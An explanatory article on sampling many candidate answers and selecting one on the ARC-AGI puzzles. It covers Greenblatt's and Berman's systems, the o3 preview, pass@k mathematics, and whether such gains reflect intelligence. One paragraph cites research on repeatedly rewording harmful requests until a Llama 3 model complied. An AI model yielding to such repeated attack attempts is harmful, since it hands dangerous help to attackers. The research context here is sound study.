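# Sampling many answers and selecting one: progress toward general intelligence or benchmark engineering?

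## The puzzles, the methods and the question

In a sample-and-select method, an AI system generates many candidate answers to a problem, then uses a check, a score or a vote to choose which to submit. The dispute over what such methods show about machine intelligence has mostly been about ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for software that relies on memorised patterns. He offered them as a measure of progress toward AGI, which loosely means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's.

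In 2024, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, solved 5% of a held-back set of these puzzles when testers asked it directly for the answers. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt built a system that had GPT-4o write thousands of small computer programs for each puzzle, tested them on the puzzle's worked examples and submitted the output of the best. It solved 43% of the same set. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists both figures and marks the 5% as a single-attempt score. The rules allow two attempts, but a second would have closed little of the 38-point gap.

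Greenblatt had not retrained GPT-4o, so either the search drew out or added a real capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, or he had built a good machine for one kind of puzzle and the extra points measure his engineering and the computing he paid for. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmark, has supported both readings. Chollet and colleagues' 2024 report counted program search guided by a language model among the "frontier AGI reasoning techniques" behind that year's gains. A few months earlier, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had remarked, in discussing Greenblatt's system, that a machine that needs 100 guesses to get the right answer does not even appear intelligent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the puzzles, still treats it as an open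 question whether massive search amounts to intelligence or to a "brute-force approximation" of it.

### The puzzles

Each ARC-AGI puzzle begins with a few solved examples, called demonstration pairs, each made of an input grid of coloured cells and its output grid. In an invented puzzle, the first input is a black six-by-six grid with a red shape of four cells and a blue shape of two. The output keeps the red shape in place and removes the blue one. The second input has a green shape of five cells, a red one of three and a single yellow cell, and only the green shape remains in the output. In the third pair, a blue shape of six cells remains and two smaller shapes are removed. The puzzle does not state the rule, but a person soon guesses that it is to erase everything except the largest shape. Colour cannot determine which shape stays, because red remains in the first pair and is removed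 in the second. The test input is a new ten-by-ten grid with a yellow shape of four cells, a red one of seven and a green one of two. The solver has to produce a black ten-by-ten grid with the red shape in its original place.

Real puzzles use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. According to ARC Prize, they typically have three demonstration pairs and one test input. The solver must choose the height and width of the output grid and fill every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. It has two attempts at each test input. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, originally gave it three, to allow for mistakes and for puzzles with some ambiguity. The limit applies only to submitted answers. A system may privately generate and discard as many candidates as its budget allows, and sample-and-select methods depend on this.

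The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. They assume what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the notions that young children have about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Vahdati and colleagues cite a New York University study in which the average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles.

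ARC Prize publishes its public set of puzzles in full but withholds two other sets, because anyone can study a published puzzle. Testers have sent the semi-private puzzles to commercial models through the companies' interfaces, so some may have leaked. The private set never goes to outside companies' models. Entrants to the official competition submit their software, which runs on the organisers' machines without internet access. Greenblatt's 43% and GPT-4o's 5% are both semi-private scores, because GPT-4o runs only on remote servers.

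| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 400 training and 400 evaluation puzzles | 1,000 training and 120 evaluation puzzles | 25 games |
| Semi-private | 100 puzzles | 120 puzzles | 55 games |
| Private | 100 puzzles | 120 puzzles | 55 games |

Comparing scores across puzzle sets gives some protection against tuning. For the 2024 leaderboard, Chollet and colleagues treated a score as overfit, meaning too closely fitted to the published puzzles, if the public and semi-private results differed by more than ten percentage points. Greenblatt's system scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one, which is good evidence that he had not tuned it to particular puzzles. The comparison cannot detect tuning to the format, because all the sets share it. Even fully secret puzzles are not completely protected, because each disclosed score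 gives entrants a faint hint about what the puzzles contain. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, estimated that competitions had disclosed some 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles by 2024.

ARC-AGI-1 tests whether a solver can infer a new rule, usually a single one, from a few examples. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but tests whether a solver can apply several rules at once or in sequence, or a rule whose application depends on the context. Chollet and colleagues wanted the second version to resist brute-force program search, in which a computer tries combinations of ready-made operations until one fits. Between them, the entries to the 2020 competition had solved 49% of the first version's private puzzles, mostly by variations on that technique. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can explore small games without instructions, work out the goal and reach it in few moves.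 The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score that compares the number of moves with a human baseline. Reasoning and retries inside the model do not count as moves, but blind trial and error in the game does.

### The methods

A sample-and-select method has three parts. The generator produces candidates, the verifier tests them, and the selector decides which one or two to submit. In Greenblatt's system, the generator was GPT-4o, which wrote programs. A computer can run a program on the demonstration inputs and compare the results with the known outputs, whereas nobody can check a bare output grid for the test input without knowing the answer.

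A program can pass this test and still be wrong. In the invented puzzle, "erase every shape of three cells or fewer" reproduces all three demonstrations but fails on the test input, where it keeps the yellow shape as well as the red one. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training open models for ARC-AGI-2, argues that it matters both how many programs that fit every demonstration a system finds and how often those programs are also correct on the test. The selector therefore needs another way to choose among passing programs. *CodeIt* (2024), which trained a model to write puzzle-solving programs, ranked them by how well they fit the demonstrations and broke ties in favour of the shorter program, on the assumption that shorter programs generalise better.

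Chollet sketched this general design in the 2019 paper that introduced the benchmark. His hypothetical solver would generate candidate programs from the demonstrations, rank those that worked by simplicity or likelihood, and use the top three. He doubted that simplicity alone would be enough. He also thought that such a solver would be useful far beyond the puzzles if it reached human level, but he called that claim highly speculative and compared it with the hopes researchers once had for chess programs, which were disappointed.

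Systems select answers in different ways. Greenblatt's used an exact test, which gives a definite result with little computation. Unit tests for software and proof checkers for mathematics serve the same purpose. Voting needs no such test. The system generates many answers and submits the most common one, which relies on correct answers matching more often than mistakes do. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 competition, used a method related to voting. Their system favoured answers that stayed stable when it changed how the puzzle was presented, for example by rotating the grids. Both kinds of agreement are only indirect evidence that an answer is correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

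Another option is a learned judge, a model that evaluates the candidates or the reasoning behind them. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), built around judgments of whole reasoning traces, solved 72.9% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A judge can assess answers that no program can test, but it may be mistaken.

Repeated revision uses feedback to shape the next candidate, not just to rank finished ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call this a refinement loop in *ARC Prize 2025*. They describe versions by Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang in which a system generates many candidate solutions, analyses how they do on the demonstrations, and uses the result to produce better ones, until a candidate gets every demonstration right. Berman's system writes its candidate rules in ordinary language and Pang's writes them in Python.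 Real systems mix these methods. Greenblatt's, for example, also had GPT-4o debug its most promising failed programs.

All of these methods use test-time compute, which is computation spent after training, while the system is answering. So do two other techniques that are often discussed alongside them. One is the long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A model of this type may try an idea, find an error and turn back within one response, without an outside program to compare finished candidates. However, it is hard for people outside a company to tell which technique a system uses. ARC Prize could only speculate about whether o1 was also searching or backtracking behind its interface.

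The other technique is test-time training. The system makes varied copies of a puzzle's demonstration pairs and adjusts the model's weights on those copies before asking for the output grid. It does not use the hidden answer. The ARChitects combined this training with their stability criterion and solved 53.5% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so their score does not measure the effect of selection alone.

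### What the puzzles are meant to measure

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. "Priors" are the knowledge built into a system before it encounters a task, and "experience" is the practice or data it gets. "Generalization difficulty" reflects how far the situations it will be judged on differ from those it has encountered. All three are relative to a scope, the range of tasks in question. If two systems have similar priors and the same amount of practice, the one that ends up with more skill across that range is more intelligent by this definition.

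Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill, which a developer can produce with unlimited priors or unlimited data. His example is a table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. With enough recorded play, it could master any video game but would have almost no capacity to cope with anything else. In his formal model, an "intelligent system" studies a task and produces a "skill program", which then handles new situations by itself. For ARC, he treats the engine that looks at a puzzle and writes a solution as the candidate for intelligence, and the solution as its product. Applying this to Greenblatt's result means judging the whole system of model, prompts, tests and selection rule, together with the knowledge that went into each.

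In its basic form, the 2019 definition does not count computation. Chollet bases the measure on information, though he mentions computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one might add. Thousands of discarded programs would not by themselves lower a system's rating, since they use no extra demonstrations. The vast amount of text and code on which OpenAI trained GPT-4o would lower the rating far more, and Chollet concedes that fully accounting for prior knowledge is generally impractical.

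He also requires that test tasks be new to the developer as well as to the system, and he calls the ability to handle such tasks developer-aware generalization. Without this condition, an engineer could solve the items of an intelligence test herself and write the solutions into a program, which would then pass using only her intelligence. Secret puzzles guard against this, but they leave open how new a task must be. Greenblatt had never seen the semi-private puzzles, yet he knew that each would be a grid transformation with demonstrations he could test a program against, and he designed his system around that. On a narrow reading he met the condition, because every puzzle had its own rule. The ARC Prize Foundation has since adopted a stricter reading for ARC-AGI-3. It treats any system prepared for that type of game in general as overfit, including one whose harness (the software around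 a model that sets its prompts, tools and number of attempts) contains strategies specific to the benchmark.

The 43% would mean something different under the other definitions of intelligence that Chollet lists, and he does not claim that his own is the only true one. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the field in 1968 as making machines do what would require intelligence in people. By that standard, a solved puzzle counts no matter how the machine solved it. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By their definition, a good result on one family of puzzles would mean little until the same method succeeded on others. José Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase of John McCarthy defines intelligence by tasks that machines have never seen and have not been prepared for, which again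 raises the question of whether building a solver for the format counts as preparation.

These are definitions of intelligence or of AI in general, and definitions of "AGI" differ in the same ways. The ARC Prize Foundation now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a system that matched people's answers with many times their effort would still fall short. Chollet has also proposed a practical test, which he and his colleagues repeat in their 2025 report: AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that test, no score on a fixed set of puzzles can establish AGI, whether or not the solver sampled, because someone may still write a new set on which the solver fails.

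## How sampling and selection raise a score

Greenblatt's system could miss a puzzle because GPT-4o never wrote a correct program for it, or because GPT-4o wrote one but the system submitted the output of an incorrect one. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Selection accuracy is the share of those problems for which the system submits a correct sample. The score is the product of the two. A system that generates a correct program for 60 of 100 puzzles, and submits that program's output for 50 of those 60, has a coverage of 60%, a selection accuracy of 83% and a score of 50%.

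### The chance that at least one sample is correct

Suppose that a model writes a correct program for a certain puzzle with probability p each time it tries, and that no try influences another. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.001, a single try will almost certainly fail. With 2,048 tries, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^2048, or about 13%, so coverage is about 87%. If p is 0.000001, coverage after the same number of tries is only about 0.2%. Coverage reaches 50% at 2,048 tries when p is roughly one in 3,000.

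Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics and programming. They point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Eventually finding an answer is therefore no evidence of a model's ability, although the number of samples it needs can be.

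In their experiments on a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. All eight models in the Pythia family stayed at zero on the same problems after 10,000 samples, perhaps because their developers had trained them on less code. On math word problems, however, a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% to 57%. The researchers checked only each sample's final answer, so some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.

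In practice nobody knows p. Brown and colleagues therefore generated N samples for each problem, counted the C correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k of those samples would include at least one. Written with binomial coefficients, where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from N, the estimate is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

If two of ten samples are correct, 56 of the 120 ways to pick three samples contain no correct one, so the estimated coverage for k = 3 is 64/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula gives 49%, and that method underestimates coverage on average. The better estimate works only up to k = N, the number of samples drawn, so it can't be used to extend a curve beyond that point.

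### Why scores rise in a nearly straight line

Greenblatt plotted his system's accuracy against the number of programs it generated. ARC Prize described the relationship as log-linear, meaning that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The formula for a single puzzle with a small p gives a different shape, in which coverage stays near zero at first, climbs from 10% to 90% as k increases about 22-fold, and then stays near 100%.

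The line appears when a benchmark mixes puzzles with very different values of p. For example, an invented benchmark could have 100 puzzles in five groups of 20. The model's chance of success on one try is one in 10 for the first group, one in 100 for the next, and so on down to one in 100,000. The table gives the expected number of puzzles with at least one correct sample.

| Samples per puzzle | p = 1/10 | p = 1/100 | p = 1/1,000 | p = 1/10,000 | p = 1/100,000 | All 100 puzzles |
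|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 75 |
| 100,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 93 |

From 10 samples to 10,000, every tenfold increase adds about 20 puzzles, or six per doubling. By the time the model has solved nearly all of one group, it has begun to solve the next. The curve flattens at both ends because it cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If all 100 puzzles had p = 1/1,000, the totals would be far from a straight line, at 1, 10, 63 and 100 for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples.

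The slope of the coverage curve at any point depends on how many puzzles are about that hard for the model. *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on generating code in modules, measures difficulty by the logarithm of k, which makes the curve a running count of problems from easy to hard. A straight line then means that the benchmark has about the same number of puzzles at each level of difficulty, which depends partly on how people chose them.

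Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this kind of explanation on Brown and colleagues' results for Pythia models and 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failure fell exponentially as k rose, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems, it fell much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^−b for some constant b. If b were 0.3, ten times as many samples would halve the remaining failures. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this pattern appears at large k only if the benchmark has a tail of very hard problems in which the number with success probability close to p varies as p^(b − 1) when p approaches zero.

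One exception supports this explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined attempts to make models comply with harmful requests, where an attacker rewords a request many times and needs only one version to work. Average success followed the slow pattern for most models but rose faster for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. That model complied with every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no very hard cases to slow the average.

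A power law and a straight line on a logarithmic axis are different curves, but they can look alike over a limited range. Brown and colleagues fitted a third formula, in which the logarithm of coverage follows a power of k. It matched most of their data well but was visibly off for one model on a set of formal proofs. All three formulas are empirical, and how well they fit depends on the mixture of problems.

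They are also unreliable beyond the measured range. At large k, coverage depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it makes almost no difference there whether a model solves an easier problem a quarter or three quarters of the time. But testers have seen few or no successes on the hardest problems. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem determine only n summary numbers (moments) of the distribution of difficulty, even if the benchmark has infinitely many problems. Predicting coverage for k larger than n therefore requires assumptions about the rest of the distribution.

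This weakens a much-repeated estimate from Chollet and colleagues' 2024 report, that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% if it generated, tested and debugged about 100 million programs per puzzle. Going from 43% at 2,048 programs to 85% at 100 million takes between 15 and 16 doublings, at about 2.7 points each. The estimate therefore assumes that the line stays nearly straight up to almost 50,000 times as many programs per puzzle as Greenblatt generated. If GPT-4o wrote no correct program for a puzzle in 2,048 tries, p might be one in 10,000 or one in ten billion, and the failures are little help in determining which. The estimate is best read as a rough indication that the necessary search would be enormous.

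A straight line is also poor evidence about how a system works. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared OpenAI's published chart for o1 with Brown and colleagues' curves for plain repeated sampling. Both looked straight between scores of roughly 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force but thought the chart gave little evidence of it.

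The curve's position is more informative. Brown and colleagues found that different models from one family had similarly shaped curves, shifted left or right along the logarithmic axis. In the invented benchmark, a model that was ten times as likely to solve each puzzle in the four harder groups would need about a tenth as many samples to reach the same coverage of those puzzles. A developer can raise a score by drawing more samples from the same model or by making correct samples more common, and a single published score does not show which the developer did.

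### Choosing among the programs that pass

For programming, Brown and colleagues treat coverage as success, because the tests that pick out a correct program also decide the score. On this basis, a DeepSeek model went from fixing 15.9% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt to 56% with 250. An ARC-AGI solver can test programs only on the demonstration pairs, but its score depends on the test grid, whose answer it does not have.

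Suppose that, for some puzzle, one program in 1,000 is right, and one in 2,000 is wrong but still reproduces every demonstration. In a batch of 2,048, on average about two right programs and one wrong one will pass the check against the demonstrations. The system discards the other 2,045 or so. The check takes almost no computation and raises the proportion of right programs from one in 1,000 to two in three. The system must still avoid selecting the false positive, the wrong program that passed.

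False positives arise because a few examples rarely determine a rule completely. The same problem occurs in ordinary programming. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, estimated that its data initially had a false positive rate of 62%. The developers reduced the rate to 4% by altering existing inputs to create more tests and removing problems that still had too few. An ARC-AGI solver cannot add tests in this way because it cannot request more demonstration pairs than the task provides.

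Some false positives are plausible misreadings, such as the rule "erase every shape of three cells or fewer" in the invented puzzle. Others contain no rule. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) found programs that measured a simple property of the input grid, such as its dimensions, and then returned an output copied from the demonstrations. Such programs can pass every check without capturing the pattern, and they can distort a vote among the survivors. Pourcel and colleagues filtered them out by checking whether a program's output was written directly into its code.

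If the system picks a survivor at random, its chance of success is the chance that at least one answer survives multiplied by the share of survivors that are right. In the example, this is about 95% times two thirds, or 64%, well below the coverage of 87%. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (2026), a study of small code-writing models, uses the corresponding formula for drawing from a fixed pool of programs. More sampling would help a random choice only slightly, because its success rate could never exceed two thirds even as coverage approached 100%.

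A better method is to run every surviving program on the test input and group those that output the same grid. Correct programs always land in the same group, even if their code looks different, because they all produce the right grid. Wrong programs may also group together if they share a mistake, or they may be spread across many groups. ARC-AGI allows two attempts, so the system submits the grids from the two largest groups. The table shows the chance of solving the example puzzle with 2,048 programs, with ties broken at random.

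| How the system chooses | If all wrong survivors give the same grid | If each wrong survivor gives a different grid |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, a random survivor | 64% | 64% |
| One attempt, the largest group | 69% | 77% |
| Two attempts, the two largest groups | 87% | 84% |

With two attempts, the system loses almost nothing to false positives in this example. When there are only two possible grids, it submits both, so the result equals coverage. The second attempt matters even more if the wrong rule is more obvious than the right one. If one program in 500 followed the same wrong rule, the right programs would usually form the smaller group, and only the second attempt would be correct. With two such wrong rules, both attempts would usually be wrong, and drawing more samples would make that more likely.

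Grouping also works for ordinary programs when the right outputs are unknown. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) runs candidates on a set of inputs and picks the program that disagrees least with the others. It does not require identical behaviour on every input, because one odd case could then split a group of good programs. Grouping is easier on ARC-AGI because only the output for the test input counts, so two programs that agree on that output are equally good even if they would differ on other grids.

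*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives one example where agreement works and one where it fails. In the first, 16 programs had to count the arrays that satisfied certain conditions. On one test input, seven programs answered 2, four answered 3, three answered 0 and two answered 1. The correct answer was 2. In the second, the programs had to add up powers of a number and print "inf" if the total exceeded a billion. All 16 agreed on all ten test inputs, but two failed on a hidden input whose total was just over the limit, printing the total instead of "inf". None of the ten test inputs had a total in that narrow range. Similarly, survivors on an ARC-AGI puzzle can all agree on a wrong grid if they rely on the same coincidence in the demonstrations.

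Sometimes none of the sampled programs fits the demonstrations. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, handled this by pairing two kinds of model. One wrote programs, which their system could check against the demonstrations. The other predicted the output grid directly and always gave an answer, but the system could not check that answer in the same way. The system used a program if it found one that fit and otherwise used the predicted grid.

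### GPT-4o and 2,048 programs

Greenblatt's system, from mid-2024, follows this scheme closely. Its prompt took considerable work. According to Jeremy Berman, who borrowed parts of it for his own system, the prompt contained a solved example, instructions to reason step by step, and several versions of each grid, including a picture and nested lists of numbers.

According to ARC Prize, GPT-4o generated 2,048 Python programs per puzzle. The system tested them on the demonstration pairs, used a rule of thumb to pick some of the more promising failures for GPT-4o to debug, and then ran the best programs on the test input.

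The resulting 43% comes from only 100 semi-private puzzles, so chance could easily have shifted it by five points either way. The 42% on the 400 public puzzles is more precise.

The increase from 5% to 43% came from several changes besides going from one sample to 2,048. GPT-4o scored 5% when it wrote the output grid directly, with a standard prompt. Greenblatt changed the prompt, asked for programs instead of grids, and added debugging as well as sampling. His chart of accuracy against k, the number of samples, isolates the effect of sampling better, and it shows accuracy rising steadily with k. However, he counted a puzzle as solved in that chart if any of the top three answers was right, whereas the official rules allow only two attempts.

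The semi-private score implies that, on many puzzles, GPT-4o with Greenblatt's prompt and debugging must have had a small but far from negligible chance of writing a correct program on any given try. If it had written one less than once in 100,000 tries on nearly every puzzle, 2,048 tries could not have produced a score anywhere near 43%.

### Berman's evolving programs

Plain sampling does not use failed attempts to improve later ones. If the first 1,000 programs are wrong, the next still has the same p. Berman's system, which led the public leaderboard in December 2024, tried to raise p during the search by having the model revise its best attempts. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman calls the method "Evolutionary Test-time Compute", after genetic algorithms, which repeatedly select and vary the fittest candidates in a population.

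His model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the company Anthropic. For each puzzle, the system went through these steps:

1. Claude wrote 50 Python programs, and another 200 if the puzzle was not among the easy ones that 50 tries could solve.
2. The system ran every program on the demonstrations. It ranked programs first by the number of output grids they got entirely right, and then by the number of correct cells in the other grids.
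3. If some program reproduced every demonstration, the system took the best two and stopped.
4. Otherwise, it showed Claude each of the ten best programs along with its errors and asked for ten revisions of each. It then repeated the process twice on a smaller scale, with five revisions of each of the five best.
5. In parallel, it built prompts that combined several programs and asked Claude for new ones based on all of them.
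6. At the end, it took the two highest-ranked programs that gave different grids for the test input and submitted both grids.

Berman added the combined prompts because a strict ranking can discard a useful idea. Suppose that 30 programs solve only the first two demonstrations and one program solves only the third. Keeping the ten best would discard the only program that solves the third. For each demonstration, the combined prompts always included at least one program that had done well on it. They were longer and more expensive, and he suspected that models attend less to long prompts, so he also kept the simpler revisions.

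Berman's system ranks programs by how many cells they get right, while Greenblatt's test is pass-or-fail. A program that gets all but two cells right fails Greenblatt's test, but Berman's system can use it as a starting point. Berman reports that plain sampling often produced programs whose output was wrong in only one or two cells.

With up to 500 programs and 31 prompts per puzzle, Berman's system scored 53.6% on the semi-private puzzles and 58.5% on the public ones. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it had to produce the grid directly. Berman beat Greenblatt by more than ten points with about a quarter as many programs. The two results do not show how much of the improvement came from revision, because Claude was also a stronger model than GPT-4o, which scored 5% on the same direct task.

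Berman compared fresh attempts with revision on 60 puzzles from the easier training set, allowing 200 calls to Claude for each puzzle. The system solved 42 puzzles when all 200 programs were fresh attempts, and 45 when it wrote 50 fresh programs and then three rounds of 50 revisions. Berman concluded that revision helps, but a difference of three puzzles in 60 could easily be chance, and he acknowledged that his budget had not allowed many large tests.

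In the run with revisions, 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later rounds, so the first 50 programs had solved about 26 puzzles. In the other run, 200 fresh programs solved 42. Going from 50 to 200 programs therefore added about 16 of the 60 puzzles, or about 13 percentage points per doubling, though these puzzles were relatively easy. Revision did at least as well as the extra samples, and perhaps slightly better.

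Berman also warned against running too many rounds with too few programs in each, because the revisions then stay close to the originals and the system stops producing new ideas. In 2025 he replaced the Python programs with rules in plain English. Other developers, including Poetiq and Land, applied related combinations of generation and checking to ARC-AGI-2.

### The o3 preview

Two weeks after Berman's result, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced scores for an unreleased version of o3, the successor to o1. ARC Prize had tested it at OpenAI's direction, using 6 samples per puzzle and then 1,024 samples per puzzle. The table is based on ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with costs calculated at $80 per million tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

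| Puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| Semi-private, 100 | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public, 400 | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| Public, 400 | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The dollar figures are estimates based on the prices of other models, because OpenAI had not set a price for this one. ARC Prize first put the cheaper semi-private run at about $20 per puzzle. Ord (2025) noticed in April that the estimate had risen to $200, after ARC Prize switched to the prices of a more expensive OpenAI model, o1-pro. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's rate of $80 per million tokens. Its table still lists $167 for the public run with six samples, which fits the old rate; at the new rate, the cost is $22. The token counts stayed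 the same throughout, so they are the safer basis for comparison.

Going from 6 samples to 1,024 takes about 7.4 doublings. The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling, and the public score rose by 1.2 points per doubling. With only two measurements, we cannot tell whether the gain per doubling was constant. Gains should shrink near the top of the scale, so the low rate does not mean that o3 used samples less efficiently than the earlier systems. Using 170 times as much computation roughly halved the share of semi-private puzzles that o3 failed, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

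A sample from o3 was much longer than one of GPT-4o's programs. The token counts for both semi-private runs average about 56,000 per sample, the length of a short book. Since samples were equally long in both runs, the additional computation evidently went to more samples, not to longer reasoning in each. In the public runs, however, samples in the larger run averaged about half as many tokens as in the smaller one, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

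OpenAI did not disclose how it pooled the samples. If each sample ended in an output grid, OpenAI had no program to run on the demonstrations and would have needed a vote, a judging model or some other rule to choose an answer. A simple vote could produce such gains. If 5% of o3's samples for a puzzle end in the right grid, and the wrong ones vary so much that no single wrong grid is as common, six samples will contain no right answer about 74% of the time. Among 1,024 samples, about 51 will have the right grid, enough to win the vote. But a vote is only one possibility, and without knowing the method, nobody outside OpenAI can divide the 87.5% into coverage and selection accuracy.

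OpenAI also didn't say what happened within a sample. Writing for ARC Prize, Chollet speculated from o3's scores and the enormous number of tokens it used that it searched through possible chains of thought, the written reasoning steps that lead to an answer. He described each chain as a kind of program in ordinary language and suggested that a second model evaluated the chains during the search. He compared this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which explores possible moves with the help of a network that judges positions.

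If Chollet was right, o3 differed from Greenblatt's and Berman's systems in how it checked its work. A computer cannot run a plan written in English the way it runs a Python program, so another model has to assess the plan, and Chollet thought this assessment might go wrong on unfamiliar problems.

The training also differed. Greenblatt and Berman had used general models that they did not retrain, but OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, which would be about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize publishes that set so that entrants can learn the format and the basic concepts, and the test uses different puzzles, but the practice may still have helped. ARC Prize had not tested an o3 without this training when it published the scores, so it could not say how much of the result depended on it.

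In April 2025, OpenAI released a model called o3 and confirmed to ARC Prize that it was different from the one tested in December. The Decoder reported that the released version scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It scored less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

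## The case that these results are progress toward general intelligence

Hardly anyone in this dispute claims that a score on these puzzles amounts to AGI. Chollet called the o3 preview a breakthrough, but he said in the same ARC Prize article that o3 was not AGI and still failed some very easy tasks. Greenblatt thinks ARC-AGI probably doesn't track general intelligence very well. Both still think machines have begun to adapt to new problems, but they disagree about when this began and which part of the system does the adapting.

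### New combinations of old knowledge

Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small procedures learned in training, which he calls vector programs. Given a prompt, the model fetches the matching procedure and applies it to the input. He argues that, with suitable training data, this "memorize, fetch, apply" routine can reach any level of skill at any task, but that it fails on tasks for which the model has no procedure. His evidence is that ARC-AGI-1 scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o, after four years of larger models and more data.

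Chollet argues that adapting to something new requires reusable procedures and the ability to combine them into a new program for the task. In the invented puzzle from the first section, a model may have procedures for finding connected shapes, counting cells, comparing numbers and erasing, but none for erasing everything except the largest shape. A chain of reasoning can put those steps in order. If o3 searched for good chains, as Chollet guessed, it could combine procedures in ways earlier models could not, which is why he called its score a qualitative change.

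Chollet has kept to this view, with qualifications. In their report on the 2025 competition, he and his colleagues describe the refinement loop as the central theme of that year's progress toward AGI. They rank the invention of chain-of-thought reasoning alongside that of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They also credit reasoning systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems for which they have no prepared method. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the bolder slogan "refinement is intelligence" to ARC Prize's organisers, and take it to mean that correcting oneself through feedback matters more than recognising patterns.

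The main objection is that a model may produce a long chain of reasoning from memory. ARC Prize raised this possibility about o1 in September 2024, three months before the o3 result. OpenAI had trained o1 on large numbers of machine-generated reasoning chains, and ARC Prize concluded that o1 memorised reasoning where earlier models had memorised answers. Such a model would do well on problems that fit a familiar line of argument but would still fail when it had to invent one.

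Later models have made this harder to rule out. ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. They believe this helps models solve the puzzles, but they cannot say by how much.

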